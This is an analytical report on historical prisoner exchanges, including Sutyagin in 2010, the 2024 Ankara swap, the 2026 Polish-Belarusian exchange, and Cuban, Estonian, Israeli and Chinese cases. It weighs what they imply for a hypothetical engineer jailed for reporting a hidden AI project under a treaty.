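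The Kremlin announced the pardons on 9 July, the day after the ten pleaded guilty, and Medvedev's spokeswoman said all four men had admitted guilt when they asked for clemency, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Russian president pardons foreign spies*. A Russian government plane flew them to Vienna, where they changed to an American one. Sutyagin and Skripal got off at Brize Norton, an air base in Oxfordshire, and the other two flew on to Washington. The Americans had supplied clothes for Sutyagin, but a Russian colonel would not let him change into them, so he arrived in Britain still in prison clothes.

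### The three former intelligence officers

Skripal, who was poisoned in England in 2018, had been a colonel in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A court convicted him in 2006 of spying for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, and sentenced him to 13 years in prison. Russian media said he had exposed dozens of Russian officers.

Alexander Zaporozhsky had been a colonel in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service. He retired in 1997 and moved to the United States, and the Russian authorities arrested him when he went back in 2001. The Moscow Times' *Who Are the Spies Russia is Swapping?* (2010) gives his sentence for treason as 18 years, which he received in 2003. (This was longer than Sutyagin's term, although Amnesty had called Sutyagin's the longest for treason since Soviet times.)

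Gennady Vasilenko was a former KGB officer whom Soviet agents had arrested in Havana in 1988 on suspicion of spying for the West. In 2006 he was sentenced to three years for illegal weapons and resisting the authorities, not for espionage, according to Fox News' *Convicts whom Russia released in a spy swap*. A former FBI spy hunter told Shenon (2010), in *Inside the FBI's Bid to Flip a Russian Spy*, that Vasilenko had refused to work for the Americans. If so, Sutyagin may not have been the only man in the exchange whom Russia had wrongly described as a Western agent.

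Russia released Skripal and Zaporozhsky even though they had certainly held real secrets. This is a more encouraging precedent for an imprisoned engineer than the Soviet refusal to let Sakharov go abroad. One difference is probably that the two colonels, if the charges were true, had already told Western governments what they knew, so keeping them in prison protected little. They had also been away from their work for years. Zaporozhsky had left the service 13 years earlier and been in custody for nine.

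An engineer who reported a hidden AI project would have revealed that it existed, but might still know how its systems worked or who else was involved. The state holding the engineer could reasonably want to wait until that knowledge was out of date before releasing them. In a fast-moving field, the technical knowledge might soon be outdated, but the names of colleagues would not.

### What the confession cost Sutyagin

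Sutyagin had a case pending at the European Court of Human Rights when he signed the confession. His mother told Amnesty International UK's *Russia* that he had opposed the deal and understood that confessing would end any chance of a fair hearing there. But in May 2011 the Court ruled unanimously in his favour. It found that Russia had detained him too long before trial, that the proceedings had taken too long, and that the unexplained change of judge gave him good reason to doubt that the trial court was independent and impartial. It awarded him €20,000.

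The judges knew about Sutyagin's confession and his claim that the circumstances had coerced him. The confession did not affect their findings, which concerned what the authorities had done by 2004. But the Court did not decide whether he was innocent. He had argued that nobody could commit espionage with published material, and that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The Court found it unnecessary to examine the first argument separately and said it had too little information to judge the second. The Russian government had told the Court that much of the file was classified.

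Sutyagin's victory in Strasbourg led Russia's Supreme Court to re-examine the case. In September 2012 it upheld the 15-year sentence, according to UPI's *Russian court upholds spy conviction* (2012). Sutyagin, by then living in London, refused to take part. The Russian authorities now also had his signed confession.

His legal position was uncertain too. He had signed a document confirming the pardon, but officials would not let him keep a copy. He also did not get the certificate that Russian prisoners receive on release, which states how long they served and the authority for their release. In *Sutyagin in Legal Limbo* (2010), the journalist and former prisoner Grigory Pasko blamed the head of the colony for handing Sutyagin over to security officers without the certificate. When Pasko met him in London, Sutyagin had only a printout of the pardon decree from the president's website, without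 Medvedev's signature.

The generals had told Sutyagin he could come back at any time, but without the papers he feared that the police could treat him as an escaped convict and send him back to Arkhangelsk. Britain had given him a six-month work visa, and *Sutyagin, Freed in Spy Swap, Yearns for Home* (The Moscow Times, 2010) reported that he did not intend to stay. Two years later he was still in Britain, and friends were still warning him not to go home. The missing certificate was a small administrative matter that the American negotiators could have settled before the flight.

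### The scientists who stayed in prison

Sutyagin said he knew of at least eight other academics in Russian prisons and would have been glad to sit next to them on the plane. He named Valentin Danilov, a physicist from Krasnoyarsk who had worked under contract for a Chinese company on equipment that simulates the effect of space on satellites. Danilov said the data he passed on were declassified. He was fully acquitted, but at a second trial he was convicted of passing secrets to China and sentenced to 14 years, which a court later cut to 13.

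Danilov did not fit an American list of people accused of spying for the West because his alleged client was China. After the ruling on Sutyagin, a representative of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly repeated the assembly's appeal to Russia to free Danilov (PACE, 2011). Danilov was paroled on 24 November 2012, aged 66, for good behaviour and health reasons, RFE/RL reported. In The Moscow Times' *Physicist Convicted of Spying for China Freed* (2012), he said he would still like somebody to tell him what secret he had sold.

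Danilov therefore waited two years and four months longer than Sutyagin, but he went home to his family and did not withdraw his claim of innocence. Sutyagin's 15-year sentence would have ended in October 2014, so the exchange shortened his imprisonment by a little over four years. Neither man could expect an easy return to research in Russia, where most scientists who have served time for espionage cannot find work in their field.

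Alexander Sypachev, whom The Hindu described as a double agent, was not part of the exchange either. The press had speculated that he would probably be the fourth man, but the pardons went to Vasilenko and the three others.

### An exchange for spies labels everyone in it a spy

The US Department of Justice had written only of "alleged contact" with Western intelligence, but on the day of the guilty pleas an Associated Press (2010) story said that the ten were being exchanged for "four Russian spies". *The Sutyagin Syndrome*, a commentary in The Moscow Times, treated the charges against Sutyagin as false but still called the swap bad news for Amnesty and the other activists who had defended his innocence, because the men who left with him were secret agents. Michael Lucibella wrote for the American Physical Society that the exchange had "essentially" branded Sutyagin a spy. Pavel Podvig,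 Sutyagin's friend and co-author, objected that taking part in a swap is not an admission of guilt.

Unlike Shcharansky, Sutyagin was not handed over separately. He travelled with the three officers, and the Kremlin announced all four men's pardons and admissions of guilt together. He was freed within two weeks of the arrests, which probably left little time to negotiate how the exchange would look, and the United States may not have thought appearances worth risking the deal for.

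The label would damage a treaty reporter's evidence as well as their reputation. A government accused of running a forbidden AI project could publish the confession and say the evidence came from a paid foreign agent. It could even write into the confession that the evidence was false. Other parties to the treaty, unsure whom to believe, would then have an excuse to do nothing. A sponsoring state that wanted to use the evidence would need to read the confession before the prisoner did.

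Refusing the "spy" label altogether could be worse for the prisoner. The officials who drew up the 2010 list wanted people with an intelligence connection, real or alleged. An engineer who had written only to an international monitoring body might have no such connection, so a government looking for spies to bring home could leave them out.

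## How was the 2024 Ankara exchange put together, and who got onto the list?

On 1 August 2024, Russia and Belarus freed 16 prisoners in return for eight Russians held in the West. The American officials who designed the deal needed Germany to give up Vadim Krasikov, an assassin, and chose some of the 16 to persuade Germany to agree. Four of the 16 faced treason charges. All four also had a British or German passport, and none seems to have held a job with access to state secrets.

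### The prisoners on each side

The 24 prisoners had been held in Russia, Belarus, the United States, Germany, Poland, Slovenia and Norway. Turkey hosted the handover at Ankara airport.

Germany released Krasikov. Slovenia released Artem Dultsev and Anna Dultseva, married spies who had posed as Argentines, and their two children flew to Moscow with them. Norway released Mikhail Mikushin, a suspected spy who had posed as a Brazilian while working at a university in Tromsø, and Poland released Pavel Rubtsov, a journalist also known as Pablo González, whom it accused of spying. The United States released the other three: Roman Seleznev, a credit card hacker; Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded shares on stolen company data; and Vadim Konoshchenok, charged with smuggling electronics and ammunition.

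The table of the 16 people freed in return takes charges and sentences from ABC News' *Who's in the massive prisoner swap between Russia and the West?* and arrest dates from The Insider's *Russia exchanges spies for political prisoners*. The time in custody for Ilya Yashin and Ksenia Fadeyeva is a minimum because it starts from the month they were sentenced.

| Prisoner | Citizenship | Main charge | Sentence | Time in custody |
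|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Whelan | US and three others | Espionage | 16 years | 5 years 7 months |
| Evan Gershkovich | US | Espionage | 16 years | 1 year 4 months |
| Alsu Kurmasheva | Russia, US | False information about the army | 6½ years | 9 months |
| Vladimir Kara-Murza | Russia, UK | Treason | 25 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Kevin Lik | Russia, Germany | Treason | 4 years | 1 year 5 months |
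| Demuri Voronin | Russia, Germany | Treason | 13 years 3 months | 3 years 5 months |
| German Moyzhes | Russia, Germany | Treason | Not yet tried | 2 months |
| Patrick Schöbel | Germany | Drug smuggling | Not yet convicted | 5 months |
| Rico Krieger | Germany | Terrorism (in Belarus) | Death | 9 months |
| Ilya Yashin | Russia | False information about the army | 8½ years | At least 1 year 7 months |
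| Andrey Pivovarov | Russia | Running an "undesirable" organisation | 4 years | 3 years 2 months |
| Oleg Orlov | Russia | Discrediting the army | 2½ years | 5 months |
| Sasha Skochilenko | Russia | False information about the army | 7 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Lilia Chanysheva | Russia | Extremism | 9½ years | 2 years 8 months |
| Ksenia Fadeyeva | Russia | Extremism | 9 years | At least 7 months |
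| Vadim Ostanin | Russia | Extremism | 9 years | 2 years 7 months |

### Russia wanted a prisoner whom the United States did not hold

On 23 August 2019, Krasikov rode a bicycle up behind Zelimkhan Khangoshvili in a Berlin park and shot him three times. Khangoshvili, a Georgian citizen who had fought Russia as a Chechen commander, had sought asylum in Germany. A Berlin court gave Krasikov a life sentence in December 2021 and found that the Russian authorities had ordered the killing. By July 2022 the American press had reported that Russia wanted him in return for US prisoners (Jolkver, 2024, *Vadim Krasikov*).

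The United States first offered people other than Krasikov. In December 2022 it traded the arms dealer Viktor Bout for Brittney Griner, a basketball player. Soon afterwards Whelan telephoned the chief US hostage negotiator, Roger Carstens, from prison to ask why he had been left behind. Slovenia also arrested the Dultsevs that December, and in January CIA officers offered the couple for Whelan. The Irish Times' *Behind the US-Russia prisoner swap* (2024) reports that Russia refused but was willing to keep talking if the Americans offered more. In November 2023 the CIA offered four spies, but not Krasikov, for Whelan and Gershkovich, and Russia refused again.

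Carstens and James Rubin, a State Department envoy, had meanwhile suggested "enlarging the problem", which meant adding prisoners on both sides until every government had enough reason to agree. Biden approved the idea in March 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *Behind the deal*, which carries a New York Times account. A larger deal could also include prisoners who would probably never have been exchanged for a spy on their own, such as Skochilenko, an artist who had replaced supermarket price tags with messages about the war in Ukraine.

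### The plan to free Navalny

Germany most wanted the release of Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, who was serving 19 years. He had recovered in Germany after being poisoned in 2020. Christo Grozev, an investigative journalist whose colleagues at Bellingcat and The Insider had helped to identify Krasikov, says that in early 2022 he proposed trading Krasikov for Navalny. The BBC's *Two years, secret talks, high stakes* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, asked his German counterpart about the same trade that autumn. He got no clear answer. Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock disliked any plan that would free Krasikov, so the White House turned to Chancellor Olaf Scholz's office.

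Carstens also pursued a deal on his own. Parkinson and Hinshaw (2025), in *How Navalny Was Saved. And How He Wasn't*, describe how he met the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich in Tel Aviv on 30 November 2023. He emailed Washington minutes beforehand, then switched off his phone. When he turned it back on, he found messages ordering him not to go. He had unofficially suggested a deal in which Germany would free Krasikov and Russia would free Navalny, Whelan and Gershkovich. Abramovich doubted that Putin would accept, but a few days later he reported, apparently surprised, that Putin was ready to release Navalny.

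On 16 January 2024 Scholz told Biden that he would include Krasikov if the deal included Navalny, and they agreed on 9 February to pursue it. Navalny died in an Arctic prison a week later. His supporters and many foreign leaders blamed Putin, while the Russian authorities said he had died of natural causes.

Accounts differ on how close Navalny had come to release. His colleague Maria Pevchikh said that Putin had received the offer in early February and that Navalny should have been free within days. The Insider describes a general consensus on an eight-for-eight exchange as early as October 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's offer of a deal without Krasikov the following month. American officials told The New York Times that they had not yet formally raised Navalny with Russia when he died. Pevchikh and the officials could both be partly right if Putin had heard of the plan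 from people like Abramovich before the CIA proposed it. According to RFE/RL, Putin later said he had been prepared to let Navalny go on condition that he never came back. The negotiations did not keep Navalny alive, so a sponsoring state cannot assume that a prisoner is safe because talks are going well.

### Choosing the names again

Navalny's widow, Yulia Navalnaya, asked Scholz not to release Krasikov. A senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on Today's Multilateral Prisoner Exchange* (2024) that Sullivan told his staff to look for a version of the deal that German politicians could defend. The staff added prisoners Germany wanted. They also added Kara-Murza, because they thought his case would help Scholz make a moral argument for freeing an assassin.

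Scholz approved Krasikov's release on 7 June. On 25 June CIA officers gave the Russians the full proposal, which covered two dozen prisoners, and Moscow accepted in mid-July. The Insider attributes some of the speed to personnel changes. Sergei Beseda, the FSB general who had led the talks, had lost interest in them, and in June Putin replaced him with Alexei Komkov. The deputy head of Germany's foreign intelligence service joined the talks at about the same time.

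US officials said the final deal largely matched their June proposal, so Washington and Berlin had settled most of the names before the Russians saw the list. Anyone campaigning for a particular prisoner would therefore have needed to reach American or German officials that spring.

Russia could still refuse to release a prisoner the United States asked for, as it did with Marc Fogel, an American teacher. The United States had also asked for him during the talks over Griner. The official on the White House call said that "we could get Paul; we couldn't get Marc" and would not explain why Russia objected.

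### How Germany released a convicted murderer

German law has no procedure for prisoner exchanges, and the Berlin court had ruled out early release because of the gravity of the crime. The government instead used Section 456a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which allows the authorities to stop enforcing a sentence when they deport the prisoner, whatever the crime. Germany had used the same provision for earlier spy swaps.

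The decision formally belonged to the federal prosecutor general, who has to follow the justice minister's orders. Prosecutors advised the ministry to keep Krasikov in prison. AFP's *'Bitter concession'* (2024) reports that the ministry overruled them on the grounds that holding him any longer risked serious harm to Germany's foreign and security interests, and that releasing him would protect the lives, health and freedom of Germans and dissidents in Russian prisons. On the Monday before the exchange, the minister, Marco Buschmann, asked the prosecutor general to release him, according to Fakti.

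Germany did not pardon Krasikov, so his conviction stands, and Germany could say it had only stopped enforcing his sentence. But Khangoshvili's widow, Manana Tsiatieva, said nobody had told her about the exchange in advance. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin confirms freed Russian hitman Vadim Krasikov is FSB agent* (2024) quotes her as saying it showed that victims' opinions did not matter to the German authorities.

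Section 456a would help a state that wanted to sponsor a jailed treaty reporter, because the minister can use it quickly and without going to court. It applies only to foreigners whom the state can deport, but those are the prisoners another government is likely to ask for.

### The four people charged with treason

Kara-Murza was charged with treason for public speeches in the United States and Europe that condemned repression in Russia and its war in Ukraine. He had revealed no secrets. He had a British passport and a US residence permit, and the *Washington Post* columns he wrote in prison had just won a Pulitzer Prize.

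Lik was a 17-year-old schoolboy when he was arrested, and rights advocates called him the youngest person convicted of treason in Russia. The court found that he had photographed a military unit's sites in Maykop, in southern Russia, and emailed the pictures to a representative of a foreign state. He was born in Germany, and he and his mother had been planning to move back there, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The Great Escape*.

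Moyzhes, a lawyer, helped Russians apply for residence permits in the European Union. FSB officers detained him in St Petersburg on 28 May 2024, and it is still unclear what he was accused of doing. The journalist Sergey Parkhomenko suggested that Russia had taken him as a hostage because of his German passport. Scholz approved the deal ten days after the arrest, which is consistent with that suggestion but does not prove it.

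Voronin's case is the closest to espionage. He was a political scientist who ran a consulting firm, and the FSB arrested him in February 2021 while he was visiting Russia. Prosecutors said he had obtained classified information about Russian forces in Syria from Ivan Safronov, a former defence reporter for *Kommersant* and *Vedomosti*, and passed it to German intelligence and the University of Zurich. Even by their account, he was an intermediary.

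None of the four had a career like that of Sergei Skripal or Alexander Zaporozhsky, the intelligence colonels exchanged in 2010. The two Americans convicted of espionage, Whelan and Gershkovich, had no official position in Russia. The Ankara exchange therefore gives little evidence of whether Russia would now release someone who had worked inside a secret programme.

### What got each person onto the list

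Nationality explains much of the list, since three of the 16 were American citizens and five were German. Two of the Germans, Schöbel and Krieger, had little in common with the others except that the German government wanted them back. Schöbel had brought cannabis gummies through a St Petersburg airport. Krieger's case was the most urgent, because a Belarusian court had sentenced him to death in June for allegedly planting a bomb on a railway. Kurmasheva, an editor at Radio Free Europe, became part of the talks soon after her arrest in October 2023, although the United States had not formally classified her as wrongly detained.

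The other seven had only Russian citizenship. According to Euromaidan Press, this was the first time Putin had agreed to include such people in an exchange with the West. (Medvedev was president during the 2010 exchange.) All seven had publicly defied the authorities, and none faced a treason charge. Yashin and Pivovarov were opposition politicians, and Orlov was co-chair of Memorial, the human rights group that won a Nobel Peace Prize in 2022. Chanysheva, Fadeyeva and Ostanin had run regional offices for Navalny. They may have been a kind of substitute for him, though that is a guess.

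Everyone in this exchange who had been accused of treason held a foreign passport, and the prisoners without one were all public dissidents. That matters for an engineer who has only a Russian or Chinese passport. With only 16 people, the pattern could be partly chance, but it is what one would expect when governments mainly ask for their own citizens and for people whose release they can easily defend to voters.

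Poor health probably helped some prisoners. Kara-Murza had nerve damage after two poisonings and had gone into a prison hospital that July, Skochilenko had a congenital heart defect, and Orlov was 71. William Courtney, a former US ambassador, told RFE/RL that the Kremlin did not want Kara-Murza to die in prison as Navalny had, because of the bad publicity, and that Moscow wanted to get rid of some of its internationally prominent prisoners (*Kurmasheva, Gershkovich, Whelan, Kara-Murza Included In Historic U.S.-Russia Prisoner Swap*). But illness alone did not get people out. More than a year later, Davidis, Orlov and Kara-Murza (2025) wrote in *Putin's pawns* that Russia still held over 1,500 political prisoners, many of them seriously ill or dying. Courtney's argument would not apply to an unknown prisoner, whose death would bring no such publicity.

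Campaigns helped too, though mostly for people who already had a government's support. In January, Emma Tucker, the editor of *The Wall Street Journal*, met Scholz's closest aides in Switzerland a few hours before Scholz discussed the exchange with Biden. Whelan's sister had recently met Biden.

### Treason prisoners who stayed behind

The exchange freed Voronin, who was accused of passing on the information, but left Safronov, the alleged source, in prison. A court had sentenced Safronov to 22 years in 2022 after a trial on secret evidence. The governments gave no official reason for leaving him out, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for his release. Germany had an obvious duty to Voronin as a German citizen and no similar duty to Safronov.

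The case of Sergei Mikhailov, a former deputy head of the FSB's Center for Information Security, is even closer to the imaginary engineer's. Sources of the television channel TV Rain, cited by The Insider, said that he and his colleagues tipped off the Americans about the hacker Seleznev, whom US agents then detained in the Maldives in 2014. Russia convicted Mikhailov of treason. If the sources are right, he was an insider who had done the United States a real service. The United States sent Seleznev home in the Ankara exchange, but Mikhailov was not among the 16. Washington may have asked for him in private and been refused, or may have thought that asking would confirm the charge.

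None of the jailed hypersonics scientists got out either. They included Anatoly Maslov, a researcher in his late seventies from Novosibirsk, who had been sentenced to 14 years that May. No official explanation is known, but Russia may have wanted to keep people who knew about weapons research, and to avoid weakening the warning that their arrests sent to colleagues. None of the scientists was a citizen of the Western countries involved in the exchange.

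Dual citizenship did not guarantee a place on the list. ABC News' *Things to know about the largest US-Russia prisoner swap in post-Soviet history* names Ksenia Khavana, a US-Russian citizen held on a treason charge, among those left out. The exchange also included none of the hundreds of Belarusian citizens held as political prisoners in Belarus. Some of their relatives and exiled activists concluded that these prisoners were not a priority for the West, and a reporter raised this with the White House the following week. The White House began its answer by stressing how difficult such negotiations were (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2024).

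### Thirteen pardons and two refusals

Putin pardoned 13 of the 16, whose names appear in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin confirms Putin pardoned 13 prisoners freed in wide ranging swap* (2024). The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, had pardoned Krieger two days earlier. The other two, Schöbel and Moyzhes, were still awaiting the outcome of their cases. They are exceptions to the rule Butler describes, that Russia convicts prisoners before it exchanges them. Moyzhes had spent only nine weeks in custody for treason, one of the gravest charges in Russian law, so a treason defendant can sometimes be exchanged before a verdict if the holding state wants the deal enough.

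Prison officials asked Kara-Murza and Yashin to sign petitions for mercy addressed to Putin. Both refused, they said at a press conference in Germany the day after the exchange. BBC's *Freed Russian dissidents refused to sign plea for mercy from Putin* (2024) reports that they admitted no guilt and did not agree to leave Russia, and that Yashin objected to his expulsion. Putin pardoned them anyway. According to TASS's *Putin signs orders pardoning swapped prisoners*, the decrees' aim was to bring home Russian citizens imprisoned abroad, rather than to show mercy.

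The Russian authorities demanded a confession from Igor Sutyagin in 2010, but they did not have to. Kara-Murza was also convicted of treason, and they pardoned him in 2024 without one. According to The Insider, a Russian pardon does not even require a petition.

The two men who refused to sign in 2024 faced a different kind of pressure than Sutyagin had, because he knew about the exchange when he signed. Kara-Murza thought on the day of his release that he might be about to be shot, and understood what was happening only when he saw the other dissidents. If he did not know about the exchange, nobody could have used the other prisoners' freedom to make him sign.

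The United States may also have had less reason to accept a demand for confessions than in 2010, when all ten agents pleaded guilty and Moscow could seek matching confessions from its prisoners. The eight Russians exchanged in 2024 made no common plea, although the Dultsevs pleaded guilty in Slovenia the day before the exchange. A state negotiating for a treaty reporter could cite Kara-Murza's pardon and ask for release without a confession. The holding state would then find it harder to discredit the reporter's evidence.

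## Do other states, China included, trade away their own citizens jailed for spying?

Cuba, East Germany, Poland, Estonia and Moldova have given up their own citizens convicted of spying or passing on secrets, and Belarus may have done so in April 2026. China has let a few such citizens leave for the United States, but as a gesture around a diplomatic visit, not in return for prisoners. Its prisoner exchanges have mainly freed foreigners.

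### Five for five at the Polish-Belarusian border

On 28 April 2026, a prisoner exchange centred on a pedestrian and cycle crossing in the Białowieża forest sent five people in each direction. The details in the table come mainly from Reform.news' *Poland Hands Over Uladzislau Nadzieika, Detained On Espionage Charges, To Belarus* (2026) and Euromaidan Press' *The Hermitage archaeologist Ukraine wanted to try is back in Russia*.

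| Prisoner | Background | Accusation | Held by | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrzej Poczobut | Journalist from Belarus's Polish minority | Inciting hatred, calling for sanctions | Belarus | Poland |
| Grzegorz Gaweł | Polish friar | Espionage | Belarus | Poland |
| Name withheld | Belarusian who had cooperated with Polish services, according to Poland | Not announced | Belarus | Poland |
| Two officers, names withheld | Moldovan intelligence service | Espionage | Russia | Moldova |
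| Alexandru Bălan | Former deputy head of Moldovan intelligence | Disclosing state secrets | Moldova | Belarus |
| Nina Popova | Wife of a Russian soldier in Transnistria | Acting against Moldova | Moldova | Russia |
| Alexander Butyagin | Russian archaeologist | Illegal excavations in Crimea | Poland | Russia |
| Uladzislau Nadzieika | Taxi driver in Białystok | Spying for Belarus | Poland | Belarus |
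| Name withheld | Not announced | Not announced | Poland | Not announced |

The Belarusian KGB and Poland's Foreign Intelligence Agency negotiated the deal with American support, according to Notes from Poland (2026). Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the work had taken two years, while a KGB official said it had taken about one. Nasha Niva's *Andrzej Poczobut exchanged for Lukashenka's spies arrested in Poland* (2026) quotes the Belarusian state news agency as dating the first talks to September 2025. Tusk was probably counting earlier attempts, including one that Belarus abandoned less than 24 hours before the planned handover. When they were exchanged, Poczobut, the prisoner Poland most wanted, had been in custody for more than five years and Gaweł for less than eight months.

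Poland could not offer enough prisoners on its own. Reform.news' *Among Those Released And Handed Over To Poland Is A Belarusian* reports that Tusk told a press conference he had persuaded Moldova and Romania to join, because the other side also wanted people accused of acting against those two countries. American officials similarly built the Ankara exchange around a prisoner in Germany. Ukraine lost the chance to try Butyagin, who was released even though a Warsaw court had approved his extradition to Ukraine on 18 March.

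### Who was the unnamed Belarusian?

The man whose name Poland kept secret is the most relevant to an imprisoned insider. Tusk said he was a Belarusian citizen who had cooperated with Polish intelligence and asked not to be identified. Belarusian state television instead named Tomasz Beroza, a Polish citizen serving 14 years for espionage. Nasha Niva's *Tusk* (2026) raised the possibility that Tusk meant Dzmitry Pazniakou, a former army officer.

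Pazniakou and Beroza were defendants in the same case. According to Pozirk's *Former officer, Polish national jailed for espionage in Belarus*, Pazniakou had commanded an air defence platoon and taught at the Military Academy, and a court in Brest gave him 19 years for treason in November 2023. The KGB accused both men of working for Polish military intelligence and said Beroza had sent Pazniakou money hidden in a parcel.

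Only three people went to Poland, so Belarus cannot have released both men along with Poczobut and Gaweł. The third man was more likely Beroza, because John Coale, the US special envoy for Belarus, counted three Poles among those released, and the Polish government's *Andrzej Poczobut released!* (2026) mentions two Polish nationals besides Poczobut. Tusk's description could still be accurate if the third man held both citizenships. If he was Pazniakou, Belarus released an army officer less than two and a half years after convicting him of treason. That would be a better precedent for an imprisoned engineer than anything in the Ankara exchange, but relying on it would be unwise.

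The Polish government states in *The Wait is Over* (2026) that the exchange aimed to free Polish citizens and people who had cooperated with Poland. Few governments publicly admit that a prisoner worked for them, and Poland did so while keeping the man's name secret. But Poland had an obligation to him as its own source. Someone who had reported an AI treaty violation to an international body would have helped many governments a little, and none of them might feel obliged to give up a prisoner in exchange for that person.

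### Moldova gives up its former deputy spy chief

Romanian authorities detained Alexandru Bălan, a former deputy director of Moldova's Information and Security Service, in September 2025 and investigated him for treason on suspicion of passing secrets to the Belarusian KGB. On 15 April 2026 a Moldovan court sentenced him in his absence to 18 months in prison. Spotmedia's *Romania approves extradition of former SIS official Alexandru Bălan* gives the charge as attempted disclosure of state secrets. Romania extradited him to Moldova on 24 April, and four days later President Maia Sandu pardoned him so that he could leave for Belarus.

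The timing suggests that the Moldovan authorities wanted the conviction and extradition at least partly to trade him. Moscow had asked for Bălan and Popova by name, Radio Moldova reported. When reporters asked whether it was safe to hand over a man who had seen so much classified material, the minister Mihai Popșoi acknowledged the difficulty but said that the physical safety of Moldovans who had served their country came first. In June Sandu stripped Bălan of his citizenship.

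Moldova therefore released an insider it considered a traitor, knowing he might tell the other side any secrets he had not already passed on. A state may still exchange a prisoner who knows secrets if it badly wants somebody back. It helped Bălan that Russia had two Moldovan officers in prison and was willing to give them up for him.

### The Eastern bloc, Cuba and Estonia

The largest trade of a state's own citizens for spies took place on the Glienicke Bridge on 11 June 1985. East Germany and Poland released about 25 people imprisoned for working for Western intelligence, most of them East German or Polish citizens. The United States released four Eastern agents, including Marian Zacharski, a Polish spy serving a life sentence for buying radar and weapons secrets in California. The Eastern governments gave up about six prisoners for each one they got back, which suggests that they placed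 little value on most of the people they released once those people had been caught and punished.

Jerzy Pawłowski, a Polish army officer and Olympic fencing champion, had served about ten years of a 25-year sentence for espionage. The authorities offered him a place in the exchange, but he chose to stay in Poland.

Cuba arrested Rolando Sarraff Trujillo, a cryptographer in its intelligence service, in November 1995 and sentenced him to 25 years for working for the CIA. It released him on 17 December 2014, after about 19 years, and the United States sent home three Cuban agents in exchange. President Barack Obama did not name him but called him one of the most important intelligence sources the United States had ever had in Cuba. US officials said his information had helped them catch several Cuban spies, including Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

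Sarraff's past work was not enough to get him out for almost two decades. He was released when Washington and Havana were about to restore diplomatic relations and needed to settle the case of Alan Gross, an American aid contractor held in Cuba. Cuba wanted its three agents in return for Gross, but the Obama administration refused to treat him as a spy. Including Sarraff let the administration describe the deal as one intelligence source for three intelligence agents, with Gross released separately on humanitarian grounds. The release of Yuri Orlov, a dissident rather than a spy, had helped the Reagan administration in a similar way in 1986.

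Estonia, like Moldova, traded away one of its own citizens jailed for spying. Aleksei Dressen, an officer of its Internal Security Service, was serving 16 years for treason after selling secrets to the FSB. In September 2014 Russian agents seized one of his former colleagues, Eston Kohver, near the border, and a Russian court later sentenced Kohver to 15 years for espionage. The two countries exchanged the men on a bridge over the Piusa river on 26 September 2015, after President Toomas Hendrik Ilves pardoned Dressen. By then Dressen had been in custody for about three and a half years.

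All these people had worked for a foreign intelligence service, or at least a court had found that they had, and that service's government asked for them. Russia seems to have been particularly willing to recover its agents, including Dressen. A treaty reporter would need a sponsoring state that was just as determined to recover them, even though it would not have the same obligation to do so.

### Ahmadreza Djalali and Mordechai Vanunu

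A foreign passport does not always get a prisoner released in an exchange. Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, was arrested during a visit to Iran in April 2016. A court sentenced him to death in 2017 on a charge of spying for Israel, which he denied. Sweden made him a citizen in 2018, while he was in prison.

In June 2024 Sweden freed Hamid Nouri, an Iranian serving a life sentence for his part in the mass execution of political prisoners in 1988. In return, Iran released Johan Floderus, a Swedish diplomat working for the European Union, and Saeed Azizi, a dual Swedish-Iranian citizen. Swedish ministers said they had asked for Djalali too, but that Iran refused to discuss him because it did not recognise him as a Swede. Dual citizenship alone cannot explain the refusal, since Iran released Azizi. Djalali had become a Swedish citizen only after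 his arrest, which gave Iran an excuse, and it probably also mattered that Iran had convicted him of helping its enemy to kill nuclear scientists. A government that tried to protect a jailed engineer by granting citizenship could meet the same objection.

Mordechai Vanunu's case is closer to the problem of a hidden AI project. In 1986 Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave *The Sunday Times* in London photographs and a description of the centre's secret weapons work. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel, where a court convicted him of treason and espionage. He served all 18 years of his sentence, about 11 of them in solitary confinement, and left prison in April 2004.

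Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu was not reporting a breach of it. Otherwise he resembles the imaginary engineer more than any of the exchanged spies do, because he had technical knowledge of a secret programme, believed the public should know about it and had not worked for a foreign intelligence service. He had supporters in many countries, but no government obtained his early release.

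Vanunu's case also suggests that a state may not let an engineer go even once their knowledge is out of date. He left Dimona in 1985, but when he completed his sentence almost two decades later, Israel barred him from leaving the country on the grounds that he could still reveal secrets. The state that jails someone decides when their information is no longer dangerous, and it may also consider the harm of letting a well-known critic speak freely abroad.

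### Whom China releases in exchanges

The two governments most involved in China's best-known prisoner exchange denied that it was an exchange. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because the United States wanted to prosecute her for fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, a businessman who organised trips to North Korea. A Chinese court sentenced Spavor to 11 years for espionage in August 2021. Kovrig had been tried that March, but the court had not announced a verdict.

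On 24 September 2021 Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors that allowed her to fly home, and the two Canadians left China within hours. Chinese officials said the Canadians had received bail for health reasons, and the White House denied any link to Meng's case. The timing makes it very hard to believe that the releases were unrelated. The trade freed two foreigners and one Chinese executive, and China did not have to give up any of its own citizens.

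An exchange with Taiwan in October 2015 is harder to classify, since Beijing regards the people of Taiwan as Chinese citizens. China released Chu Kung-hsun and Hsu Chang-kuo, two colonels in Taiwan's military intelligence whom it had held since 2006. Taiwan released Li Zhihao, a Chinese agent serving a life sentence. In practice each side got its own people back. The colonels had spied on China for their own government, so neither had betrayed a Chinese employer.

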